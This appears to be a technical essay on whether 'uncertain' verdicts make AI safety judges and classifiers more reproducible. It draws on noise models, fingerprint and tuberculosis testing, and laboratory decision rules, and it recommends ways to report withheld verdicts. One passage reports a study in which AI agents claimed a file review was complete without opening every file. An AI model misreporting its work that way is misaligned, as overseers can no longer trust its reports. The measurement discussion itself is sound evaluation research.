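The tester also has to decide which sources of variation to include. In the proof by Black and colleagues, the random state can contain any choice that the developer considers arbitrary, not just the seed. A tester could pick one of several equivalent wordings of the safety policy at random for each run. The test would then withhold verdicts that depend on the wording. Plain reruns would have missed this dependence for judges such as Gemini 3 Flash in the experiments by Weng and colleagues. The test would probably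 withhold more verdicts overall, and its guarantee would cover only the wordings on the tester's list.

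## Whether a third outcome makes results more reproducible

If an evaluation allows an "uncertain" outcome, two runs will seldom rate the same item safe in one and unsafe in the other. But the third outcome adds a second boundary, and an item can cross either one between runs. If scores are evenly spread, a modest "uncertain" band cuts direct reversals between safe and unsafe by about 90% but nearly doubles the total number of changed verdicts.

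### One threshold becomes two edges

In the earlier example of the noise model, the standard deviation s between runs was 0.05 and the density f near the threshold was 0.5. With a single threshold, the flip rate F was 2.8%.

Now suppose the evaluation, which has a threshold of 0.5, withholds its verdict on items scoring from 0.45 to 0.55. It calls items with lower scores safe and items with higher scores unsafe, and it withholds 5% of verdicts.

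Each edge of the band acts as a threshold. Two runs fall on opposite sides of 0.45 for 2.8% of items, and on opposite sides of 0.55 for 2.8%. Adding these gives 5.6%, but that counts an item twice if it scores below 0.45 in one run and above 0.55 in the other. If R is the share of items with such a direct reversal, then

all changes = 2F − R

A direct reversal requires the whole band to fit between the two scores. If the band has width b and the scores are a distance D apart, this happens for a share f × (D − b) of items when D is larger than b, and for none otherwise. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.05, or 0.071. They are therefore more than 0.1 apart in 15.7% of pairs, and in those pairs the gap exceeds 0.1 by an average of 0.032. This gives

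R = 0.5 × 0.157 × 0.032 = 0.25%

and a total of 5.64% − 0.25%, or 5.4%. The same steps give the other rows with a band. Averaging nine runs divides s by three.

| Rule | Withheld | Direct reversals | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Band of 0.05 either side | 5% | 0.25% | 5.4% |
| Band of 0.10 either side | 10% | 0.005% | 5.6% |
| Single threshold, nine runs averaged | 0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
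| Band of 0.05 either side, nine runs averaged | 5% | about 0% | 1.9% |

In an evaluation of 10,000 items, a single threshold produces about 282 reversals. With the narrower band, 25 items reverse, 257 change from a verdict to "uncertain", and 257 change from "uncertain" to a verdict. The first two groups total 282, so the band has not made a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict any more likely to be repeated. Most of the verdicts that aren't repeated now become "uncertain" instead of reversing, and the 257 items that start as "uncertain" are additional changes.

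"Uncertain" is also the least repeatable of the three outcomes. About half of the 500 items marked "uncertain" in the first run get a verdict in the second. With the wider band, the share is 28%.

Averaging is the only method in the table that reduces both kinds of change, but it requires nine times as many runs. It does not help with a frozen classifier, because the score is the same each time.

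These totals depend on items being evenly spread. The number of flips at each edge is proportional to the density of items there, so a band reduces the total if most doubtful items are in the middle of it and few are near its edges. If the band is wide enough to prevent reversals, 2.3% of items would change with a density of 0.2 at each edge, and 11.3% would change with a density of 1. A tester can estimate the density at each edge from one run before choosing the band.

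Yorke widened an existing middle category by counting the smallest preferences (half a point on the scale from −2 to 2) as ties. Changes between identical runs fell only from 21.2% to 19.3%.

### What counts as the same result

A judge might call the lock answer "safe" in one run and "uncertain" in the next. One could count these runs as agreeing, because "uncertain" does not contradict "safe". By that definition, the narrower band raises agreement between two runs from 97.2% of items to 99.75%. This definition is useful to a reader who wants to know whether an answer published as "safe" might be judged "unsafe" in another run.

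But a team may respond to a withheld verdict by sending the answer to a reviewer or delaying a release, and it would do neither after a "safe" verdict. If a move into or out of "uncertain" counts as a changed result, agreement falls from 97.2% to 94.6%. Black and colleagues count a withheld verdict as a disagreement in their 2(α + β) bound but not in their experiments, which found no reversals.

Suppose a direct reversal carries a penalty of 1 and a move into or out of "uncertain" carries a penalty of c. The band prevents F − R reversals but creates twice as many moves into or out of "uncertain". Leaving aside the penalty for withholding a verdict, the band is therefore worthwhile only if c is below one half.

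Sometimes a later rule converts "uncertain" items to safe or unsafe. If a pass mark counts them all as unsafe, only the lower edge of the uncertain range affects the result. This has the same effect as moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45, and 2.8% of items still change verdict.

An evaluation that withheld every verdict would agree with itself perfectly under either definition. Agreement rates therefore mean little without the coverage.

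### Answers that overlap

*Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) turns the first definition into a mathematical guarantee. An ordinary classifier scores each label and returns the one with the highest score, an operation called argmax. If two labels are nearly tied, a tiny change in the scores can change which one is returned. The inflated argmax instead returns a set of every label that a small change in the scores could put clearly in first place.

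With two labels, the possible sets are "safe", "unsafe" and both together, which amounts to "uncertain". A parameter ε controls how much change the rule tolerates. It returns a single label only if that label's score is at least

0.5 + ε ÷ (2√2)

For ε = 0.05, the rule returns both labels for scores between 0.482 and 0.518. A score has to move by at least the width of this band, about 0.035, to change from one single label to the other.

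Soloff and colleagues count two outputs as consistent if they share at least one label, so "safe" is consistent with "safe or unsafe" but not with "unsafe". To keep the scores from moving too far, they also use bagging, which means training many models on random parts of the training data and averaging their scores.

The guarantee concerns what happens when a developer removes one training example and trains again. With two labels, n training examples, and models that each see a random half of them, the share of possible removals that produce an inconsistent output is at most

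1 ÷ (2ε²(n − 1))

For 10,000 examples and ε = 0.05, the limit is 2%, so for any given answer, at most 200 examples could, if removed, turn a plain "safe" into a plain "unsafe" or the reverse. The guarantee holds for any learning method and any data, even if an adversary chose the answer. Doubling ε doubles the width of the band and cuts the limit to 0.5%.

Soloff and colleagues tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with each average taken over 200 models. The sets of labels it returned contained 1.018 labels on average, so at most 1.8% of pictures got more than one. The method returned the correct label alone for 88.6% of pictures, compared with 89.3% for bagging with an ordinary argmax and 87.9% for a single model.

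For the least stable picture, about 14% of the removals tested gave inconsistent sets. The formula for ten classes would allow only 0.6%, but that limit applies to an average over every possible random half of the data. The 14% probably reflects the chance differences that remain with 200 models. A developer who wants the full protection may need many more models.

The theorem does not cover a new random seed or a rerun of a judge. An uncertain band can still reduce direct reversals in these cases, but it has to be wide enough for the noise. With a noise of 0.05, a band from 0.482 to 0.518 would only halve direct reversals, from 2.8% to 1.4%. The method relies on averaging to make such a narrow band sufficient.

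Overlap is also a lenient standard, which Soloff and colleagues call minimal. If three runs return "safe", "uncertain" and "unsafe" in that order, each consecutive pair is consistent, but the first and third runs contradict each other. Comparing each new run only with the previous one could miss a complete reversal.

They mention the Jaccard index as a stricter alternative: the number of labels the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two identical outputs score 1, "safe" and "unsafe" score 0, and "safe" and "uncertain" score ½. A move into or out of "uncertain" thus counts as half a change. In the noise model, the average disagreement is then

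R + ½ × (2F − 2R) = F

By this measure, adding a third outcome leaves the disagreement between two runs at exactly 2.8%, however many verdicts the evaluation withholds, because the width of the band cancels out.

### Fingerprint examiners who repeat their own work

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene with a clean print from a known person. They can conclude that both came from the same finger, exclude that finger, or call the comparison inconclusive. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues had 72 examiners each judge 25 pairs of prints that they had first judged about seven months earlier. The examiners did not know they had seen the pairs before. The researchers knew which prints matched.

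| First decision | Number retested | Repeated | Moved to no conclusion | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger, correct | 265 | 89.1% | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| Different finger, correct | 470 | 90.6% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Different finger, wrong | 226 | 30.1% | 49.1% | 20.8% |

Among the correct decisions, 64 changed to no conclusion and nine reversed. The wrong exclusions were much less stable, and a retest caught most of them. This is encouraging for fingerprint work, but a retest would rarely catch the errors of judges that make the same mistake in nearly every run.

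A different part of the test shows the two edges at work. Before each comparison, the examiner rated the crime-scene print as good enough to identify someone, good enough only to exclude someone, or of no value. Grouping the 1,403 repeated ratings in different ways gives:

| Categories compared | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Good enough to identify, or not | 10.3% |
| Of no value, or not | 6.4% |
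| All three categories | 15.4% |
| Direct reversals between "no value" and "good enough to identify" | 1.3% |

The total follows the formula: 10.3% + 6.4% − 1.3% = 15.4%. A middle category made complete reversals rare but raised the number of changes. Examiners repeated 93% of their "good enough to identify" ratings and 85% of their "no value" ratings, but only 55% of the ratings in between. That 55% is close to the 49% repeat rate for "uncertain" in the noise model with the narrower band.

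The long delay explains little of this. When examiners saw the same print again within the original test, typically after a week, they still changed 11.2% of their three-way ratings.

However, every examiner in the study could choose any of the three categories. The two-way figures come from merging categories afterwards, so they cannot show how the examiners would have decided if they had had only two.

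For these examiners, unstable cases were almost always ambiguous. The original examiners had all agreed on 257 of the matching pairs about whether the pair supported an identification, and on the retest, examiners changed that decision for only two of those pairs. AI judges change their verdicts on clear cases more often, so an "uncertain" verdict from an AI judge is weaker evidence that people would disagree about the case.

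### Borderline results in tuberculosis testing

QuantiFERON is a blood test for tuberculosis infection. It measures how much interferon-gamma, a signalling protein, blood cells release when exposed to proteins from the bacterium. A result of 0.35 international units per millilitre or more is positive.

*Occupational Screening for Tuberculosis and the Use of a Borderline Zone* looked at German healthcare workers who took the test more than once. Of those who were negative at first, 2.8% (21 people) later tested positive. Among people whose two results both lay outside a borderline zone from 0.2 to 0.7, this fell to 1.2% (8 people). The zone therefore excluded 13 of the 21 apparent new infections and, judging by the percentages, roughly a tenth of the people compared. Follow-up screening found no active tuberculosis.

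This analysis uses the lenient definition of reproducibility, since it leaves out anyone who moved into or out of the zone. The second test also used new blood, and some of the workers could have caught tuberculosis between tests, so some changes in results may have been real. A borderline zone can hide real changes as well as false ones. An "uncertain" band could likewise hide a real change if a new version of a model became slightly more likely to give harmful answers.

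Results inside such a zone are unstable. *A detailed analysis of borderline results in the QuantiFERON-TB Gold-Plus assay* followed 43 people who took a newer version of the test, which uses two tubes. For the first tube, 6 of 29 people with a result just below the threshold later tested positive at least once, and 5 of 9 with a result just above it later tested negative. For the second tube, the figures were 4 of 14 and 9 of 11.

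These numbers are small, but *Delineating a Retesting Zone Using Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* found a similar pattern among 862 healthcare workers in the United States. If a worker's first positive result was between 0.35 and 1.11, the next result had a 75% chance of being negative.

A person whose true level was exactly at the threshold would change sides on only half of retests, so this alone doesn't explain the 75%. Most of these workers were probably uninfected, with true levels well below 0.35, so a weak positive was more likely to be a low level that measured high by chance than a high level that measured low. Most safety evaluations also contain far more safe answers than unsafe ones, so a score just above the threshold will probably fall on a rerun.

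If testers rerun only the answers weakly judged "unsafe" and accept the new results, some will become "safe", but answers just below the threshold can't become "unsafe" because they aren't rerun. The reported unsafe rate would fall even if the model had not changed. Testers therefore need to retest answers on both sides of the threshold.

Using the middle zone as a reason to test again can avoid most of the extra runs that averaging requires. Suppose the evaluation runs every item once, then runs an item nine more times if its first score was within 0.10 of the threshold. It averages those nine scores and gives a safe or unsafe verdict. In the noise model, the flip rate is about 0.95%, almost the same as when every item gets nine runs. Only 10% of items need the extra runs, so the average is 1.9 runs per item.

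This assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. If a judge's score sometimes jumps across the whole scale, the first run can put a doubtful item well outside the zone, and the evaluation will never retest it.

### The missing test on safety judges

No published experiment appears to have compared two-way and three-way verdicts from the same safety judge on the same stored answers over repeated runs, though several come close.

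In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a Claude Opus judge with two possible verdicts, safe or unsafe, graded each stored answer five times. The judge was unanimous on 98.67% of the answers, and the average share of minority votes was 0.35%. These figures imply a flip rate of about 0.6%. The true rate could be a little different, because the script recorded any failed call to the judge as "safe" and did not count the failures.

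*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses three labels, none of which is "uncertain". It asked AI agents to review large sets of files and examined the 774 runs in which an agent had not opened every file. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, labeled each run by whether the agent's report admitted that files were unopened, left this out, or claimed that the review was complete. When the judge labeled identical text eight times, it gave the same label every time for 705 runs and varied on the other 69 (8.9%).

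In 43 of the 69, the judge was divided between "left it out" and "claimed it was complete". The paper's main result merges those two labels as "misleading". If no other label came up in those 43 runs, merging leaves 26 divided runs, or 3.4%. Keeping the labels separate would then have more than doubled the share of divided runs, as expected when a second boundary is added. But "left it out" is a definite finding about the agent, and a judge may apply it more or less consistently than a label that means "I cannot tell".

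A similar calculation with Larsen's labels of refusal, partial compliance and full compliance shows that 4.3% of prompts got both a refusal and full compliance among their 20 answers. This is the sum of the shares of prompts that were unstable under each way of merging partial compliance with another label, minus the share that was unstable when all three labels were kept separate (17.8% + 11.4% − 24.9%). Most of that variation came from the tested models, so the result is little evidence of how consistently the judge used the middle label.

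The best evidence that an "uncertain" range would capture the unstable verdicts comes from outside AI safety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran Jev, a judge that returns a probability, five times on chemistry answers and a small set of medical ones. About 3% of the chemistry verdicts changed at least once, depending on the prompt. For every verdict that changed, the average probability over the five runs was between 0.4 and 0.6. Marking results in that range "uncertain" would have removed all the reversals, at least for a tester who had the five-run average. The paper does not report how many items crossed 0.4 or 0.6 between runs, where results could still change between a verdict and "uncertain".

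A direct test could use 2,000 stored answers, so that the tested model cannot affect the results. At a flip rate of 0.6%, two runs over 2,000 ordinary answers would differ on only about 12, too few to show whether flips had fallen by 90%. Half the answers should therefore be close to the judge's threshold. The experimenters would have to choose these using a separate set of runs, because an answer that looks close in one run is often less close in the next. They could then weight the results to match the mix of answers in a normal evaluation.

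The experiment would compare four procedures:

| Procedure | Verdicts allowed | Judge runs per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Safe, unsafe | 1 |
| Same prompt with "uncertain" added | Safe, unsafe, uncertain | 1 |
| Majority of five ordinary runs | Safe, unsafe | 5 |
| Five ordinary runs, withheld unless unanimous | Safe, unsafe, uncertain | 5 |

Repeating each procedure ten times gives 45 pairs of results per answer. The last two procedures can share the same 50 runs, and ten of those can also serve as the runs for the ordinary prompt. Each answer then needs 60 judge runs, or 120,000 in total. The experimenters should alternate the procedures within a short period and record the judge's version, so that they don't mistake an update to the judge for an effect of the third outcome.

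Comparing the last two procedures would show the effect of withholding a verdict when the number of runs stays the same. The second procedure is included because adding an "uncertain" option to the prompt may change more than the verdicts near the old threshold. For example, a judge could start using "uncertain" for answers that it previously called unsafe in every run. Yorke's tie rate more than doubled when the judge's instructions changed.

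Each answer also needs labels from several people, perhaps ten, who apply the same rubric. The pairs of strict and lenient labels that Weng and colleagues used are cheaper, but they cannot show how evenly people divide. With ten labels per answer, the experimenters could check whether people also find the "uncertain" answers doubtful, and count how many answers each procedure passes as safe when most people call them unsafe.

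If "uncertain" is only a band around a noisy score, the second procedure should have far fewer direct reversals than the first but up to twice as many changes in total. A total below the ordinary flip rate would suggest that the judge recognises the same doubtful answers each time. The human labels would then show whether those answers are ambiguous or just consistently difficult for this judge.

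Developers could use the same stored answers to test the effect of retraining. They would train a classifier with 20 different random seeds, use ten of the trained versions to choose the "uncertain" band, and count reversals and other verdict changes among the remaining ten. Choosing the band and measuring its effect on the same ten versions would make the band look more effective than it is.

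## How to report withheld verdicts

When an evaluation withholds some verdicts, its published result depends on how it counts them. The reason an answer has no plain "safe" or "unsafe" label also matters, because evaluations use middle labels for three different things.

### Three labels that look alike

"Partial compliance" describes the tested model's answer. For example, a judge might choose this label in all 20 runs for the lock answer, which condemns burglary but mentions a tension wrench. "Uncertain" describes the judge's result when its runs split 11 to 9 or its score falls inside the band. "No verdict" means the test failed because the provider returned an error, the software could not read the judge's output, or part of an agent's log was missing.

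The right response depends on why the verdict was withheld. For partial compliance, the rubric has to state whether it counts as unsafe. An uncertain answer needs more runs or a human reader, while a failed run may only need repeating.

Medical researchers make a similar distinction between two kinds of inconclusive result. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (2013), call a result invalid if the test went wrong, as with a contaminated urine sample, and valid if the test worked but the result was neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. They recommend putting valid inconclusive results in the main table and listing invalid ones separately with their causes.

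The causes matter because failures may not be random. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of heart ultrasound in which the weight of a calcified valve was related to whether doctors could read the image. A judge might similarly fail more often on harmful answers, for example by refusing to grade instructions for a bomb. A script that records failed calls as "safe", like the one in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, would then mislabel some of the worst answers.

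They also expect a valid inconclusive result to recur on a repeat test, apart from measurement error. An "uncertain" label from one noisy run does not meet this standard. In the noise model with the narrower band, about half of the items labeled "uncertain" on one run got a verdict on the next. Basing the label on several runs makes it more repeatable.

Existing safety classifiers can blur these meanings. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes classifiers that label content "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or on the application using the classifier. But to create the training labels, the Qwen team trained a strict model and a permissive one on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, then labeled an example "controversial" if the two models disagreed on it. The label therefore also reflects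 how close an example was to the two models' thresholds.

To test Qwen3Guard on two-label benchmarks, the team counted "controversial" as unsafe in a strict mode and as safe in a loose mode. The choice made a large difference to the F1 score of the largest model on prompts in English:

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 86.2 | 86.3 |

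The report gives Qwen3Guard an average of 90.0, the highest in its comparison, because it uses the better mode for each benchmark, as a note under the table explains. With either mode used throughout, Qwen3Guard would have come second to PolyGuard, which averaged 87.0. A user can reasonably choose the mode that suits their policy, but must choose without knowing which one will score better.

*SentGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks a chatbot's answer after every sentence. The filter has a strict mode that treats "uncertain" as unsafe and a loose mode that does not. If the filter's output contains no valid label, the software looks for keywords in the first line, so an output without a valid label can still produce an ordinary verdict.

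### One set of verdicts, four unsafe rates

Suppose a judge evaluates 200 answers and calls 150 safe and 30 unsafe, withholding its verdict on the other 20. A tester could record these results in Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Inspect converts each label into a number and averages the numbers. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* gives the default conversions, which would produce these results:

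| How the tester records the 20 withheld verdicts | What Inspect does | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| New label "uncertain", with unsafe = 1 and safe = 0 | Counts each as 0, the same as safe | 15% |
| "Unscored" | Leaves them out | 16.7% |
| "Partial" | Counts each as 0.5 | 20% |
| New label "uncertain", with safe = 1 and unsafe = 0 | Counts each as 0, the same as unsafe | 25% |

The first and last rows differ only in whether the tester's scale measures danger or safety. Inspect converts any label it does not recognise to 0 unless the tester supplies a different conversion, so a tester who adds an "uncertain" label could choose between 15% and 25% without realising it.

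According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect counts an answer in the wrong format against the tested model, but records an unreadable grade from the judge as "unscored" and excludes it from the average. Inspect also reports how many items it scored, but this count can hide withheld verdicts when testers run each item several times. By default, Inspect averages only the runs that have a score. If a tester records withheld verdicts as "unscored", an item with four withheld verdicts and one "safe" verdict counts as fully scored and safe.

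A report can avoid these problems by giving all three counts and the range from 15% to 25%. The unsafe rate is 15% if all 20 withheld answers are safe and 25% if all 20 are unsafe.

### What goes wrong when testers drop the hard cases

Let c be the coverage, r the unsafe rate among answers with a verdict, and h the unsafe rate among withheld answers. If the judge's verdicts are correct, then

true unsafe rate = c × r + (1 − c) × h

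Dropping the withheld answers gives r, which is 16.7% in the example. This equals the true rate only if h = r, which would mean that only about 3 of the 20 withheld answers were unsafe. But if a calibrated judge withholds verdicts on scores near 0.5, about half of the withheld answers will be unsafe. If 10 of the 20 are unsafe, the true rate is 20%. If the hard cases are mostly dangerous and 16 of the 20 are unsafe, it is 23%.

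In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, 4.6% of the 1,040 answers were successful attacks according to the human labels. Dropping every answer on which the eight evaluators disagreed would lower that rate to 1.0% (9 of 928).

Dropping inconclusive results can also hide false alarms. Shinkins and colleagues work through a study of CT scans for bladder cancer in which 111 results, about 15%, were valid but inconclusive. The researchers had counted these as positive, because the patients would need a further examination anyway. Leaving them out would have made the scan look almost perfect:

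| Measure | Inconclusive results left out | Counted as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the scan found | 94% | 95% |
| Healthy patients with a negative result | 100% | 83% |
| Positive results that were really cancer | 99% | 58% |

The medical reporting guideline STARD, as set out in the EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, encourages researchers to report how many results were indeterminate and why. It also describes a worst-case analysis that treats every indeterminate result as an error, which requires knowing whether each patient has the disease. A safety evaluation seldom has a correct label for every answer, so the nearest equivalent is to count every answer with a withheld verdict as unsafe.

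A guideline does not guarantee good reporting. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies of medical tests and found that only 35% reported inconclusive results adequately.

### Fixing the rule before the test

Testing laboratories face the same problem when a measurement falls close to a legal or technical limit. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international association of bodies that accredit laboratories, describes how to allow for measurement error when deciding whether an item passes or fails. If a laboratory compares the measurement with the limit without allowing for this error, an item that measures exactly at the limit has up to a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it.

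A guard band is a margin between the official limit and the value a laboratory will accept. Laboratories often make it as wide as the expanded uncertainty, which is about two standard deviations. An item that passes with this margin has less than a 2.5% chance of really exceeding the limit, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

ILAC also describes a rule with four outcomes. Applied to the earlier 500-answer evaluation, with a limit of 10% unsafe and a standard deviation of 1.3 points, it gives:

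| Measured unsafe rate | Statement |
|---|---|
| Below 7.4% | Pass |
| 7.4% to 10% | Conditional pass |
| 10% to 12.6% | Conditional fail |
| Above 12.6% | Fail |

The electronics company Rohde & Schwarz uses these four outcomes in its calibration reports, according to its *Decision Rule for making Statements of Conformity* (2021). The two conditional outcomes show which side of the limit the measurement fell on, which a single "uncertain" label would not. An AI evaluation can keep the same information for each answer by publishing the judge's score or how its verdicts split across runs.

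The same measurement can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wide one. ILAC therefore expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before anyone takes a measurement, and the laboratory has to state the rule in its report. Safety testers should likewise decide the edges of the uncertain band, the number of runs and how to treat unresolved answers before they see the tested model's results.

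Testers should also use the same band for every developer. ILAC gives the example of anti-doping laboratories, which all use the same fixed guard band for a given limit, whatever their own measurement uncertainty. If each safety tester set the band according to the noise in its own judge, the tester with the noisiest judge could withhold the most verdicts.

The guard band's direction depends on which error is worse. Police allow a margin above the speed limit so that they fine only drivers who were almost certainly speeding. A safety evaluation should put the margin below the limit, because a wrong pass could endanger the public. ILAC, citing JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the main reference on the subject, notes that a pass-or-fail rule that protects consumers always increases the producer's risk. Here, that means more models that are actually safe enough would fail.

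Testers also need a minimum coverage, perhaps 90% overall and 80% for each kind of hazard. If coverage fell below either limit, they would report that the test was inconclusive instead of publishing a single rate. Each hazard needs its own limit because withheld answers can cluster. If 15 of the 20 withheld answers concerned one hazard with 25 prompts, coverage would be 90% overall but only 40% for that hazard.

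### Human review, and questions with two right answers

Human reviewers can narrow the range of possible unsafe rates. Suppose several people read the 20 withheld answers and agree that 9 are unsafe and 6 are safe, but disagree on the other 5. The evaluation then has 39 unsafe answers, 156 safe ones and 5 unresolved, so the range shrinks from 15–25% to 19.5–22%. If the rule counts unresolved answers as unsafe, the final unsafe rate is 22%.

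The reviewers should not know which model wrote an answer or how the judge voted. Mixing in some answers that the judge did decide makes it harder to guess which ones are doubtful. It also lets the reviewers check the judge's confident verdicts, since the range does not account for errors in those.

In a large evaluation, people can review a random sample of the cases with withheld verdicts. If a judge withholds 2,000 of 20,000 verdicts, and reviewers find that 90 of 200 sampled cases are unsafe, the estimated unsafe rate for the withheld group is 45%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The withheld group is a tenth of the evaluation, so this adds only 0.35 points of error to the overall rate.

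Reviewers need a way to say that both labels are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced-choice ratings, where each person picks one label, with "response set" ratings, where each person selects every label that could reasonably apply.

Suppose ten people make a forced choice about the lock answer and split 5 to 5. Half may be sure it is safe and half sure it is unsafe, or all ten may think the rubric allows either label and have picked one arbitrarily. The votes are the same in both cases, but the response sets would differ. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot in general reveal which labels people consider reasonable, even if nobody makes a mistake. Adding a "maybe" option fixes this, as long as people always choose it when both labels seem reasonable.

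In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. Their dataset of real online comments had no separate option because it combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how often people in that group would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable label. Of the five judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet best matched people's decisions about which comments to allow when they assumed a rate of 20% or less, and Mistral Small did when they assumed 30% or more.

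The later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 30% worse than judges selected using response sets, because people and models resolve doubt differently. If a person and a judge both find either label reasonable, but the person tends to pick "safe" and the judge tends to pick "unsafe", forced choices make the judge look wrong.

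When most reviewers accept both labels, the rubric needs to be clearer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that forcing a model to choose in such cases leaves a decision about values to the model, while making the result look as if it followed from the rubric. Forcing a choice also deprives researchers of the borderline cases they would use to improve the rubric. Testers can revise the rubric for the next evaluation, but should apply the agreed default in the current one. Otherwise they could change the definition of "unsafe" after seeing which systems would fail.

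### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance covers noisy judges but has less to offer on withheld verdicts. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union advises testers to:

- take particular care with judges that can vary between runs, and weigh them against rule-based grading
- remember that outputs can vary even at temperature zero
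- check the judge against human judgements on a representative sample
- keep the judge's logs as well as the tested model's
- report standard errors or another measure of uncertainty

The network also suggests using several judges or rubrics, and says it is best practice to agree on the experiments before testing starts. However, the document mainly concerns tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results, where a rule for "uncertain" verdicts would matter most.

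NIST, the US standards agency, has taken a similar direction. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026, and one of the guide's three main sections covers analysing and reporting results. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show how a more detailed statistical model can often measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely. Both documents concern benchmarks in general rather than safety verdicts.

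### Objections

Developers could use a third outcome to hide failures. Suppose a developer widens the uncertain band so that 15 of the 30 unsafe answers become "uncertain". Dropping withheld answers would then lower the unsafe rate from 16.7% to 9.1%. But the upper end of the range stays at 25% because it counts every answer that did not get a "safe" verdict, so withholding more verdicts can never lower it. If unresolved answers count as unsafe, the developer can benefit from the wider band only by also controlling the human review, so someone independent should choose the reviewers.

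Different coverage also makes models harder to compare. Suppose a second model has 164 safe answers, 32 unsafe and 4 withheld. If testers drop the withheld answers, its unsafe rate is 16.3%, slightly below the first model's 16.7%. But its range is 16–18%, which lies inside the first model's range of 15–25%, so the test does not show which model is safer. Forcing a verdict on every answer would rank the models, but the ranking would depend on verdicts that could easily change on a rerun. It is better to keep the same band for both models and have people review the withheld answers. If testers adjusted the band until both models had equal coverage, the judge could give identical answers different labels depending on which model wrote them.

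Reporting a range shows when human review could change the decision to release a model. This addresses another objection, that a developer must either release the model or not, so "uncertain" only postpones the decision. With a range of 15–25%, the model fails a limit of 10% and passes a limit of 30%, regardless of the withheld answers. If the limit is 20%, or 40 unsafe answers, the outcome depends on whether more than 10 of the 20 withheld answers are unsafe, so human review could change it. If doubt remains after the review, the default applies.

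Developers have used such a default for whole models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as ASL-3. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but said it could no longer clearly rule that out. A report of a withheld verdict should also state whether the test results were mixed or the necessary tests were missing, because finishing the tests can solve only the second problem.

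Finally, a report could publish a flip rate or an error bar instead of a third outcome. This is often better for an evaluation that reports only an overall rate. If the verdicts on the 20 withheld answers are independent coin tosses, about 10 will be unsafe, and the overall rate will be about 20% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The full range of 15–25% then greatly overstates the uncertainty. The ends of that range are realistic only if the withheld answers have something in common, such as all depending on whether general information about tools counts as help. In that case, an error bar based on independent flips would be too narrow, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not shrink the range.

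An overall flip rate also does not show which answers are doubtful. A developer about to retrain a model on individual verdicts, or a reviewer with time to read only 20 of the 200 answers, needs a list of the doubtful ones.
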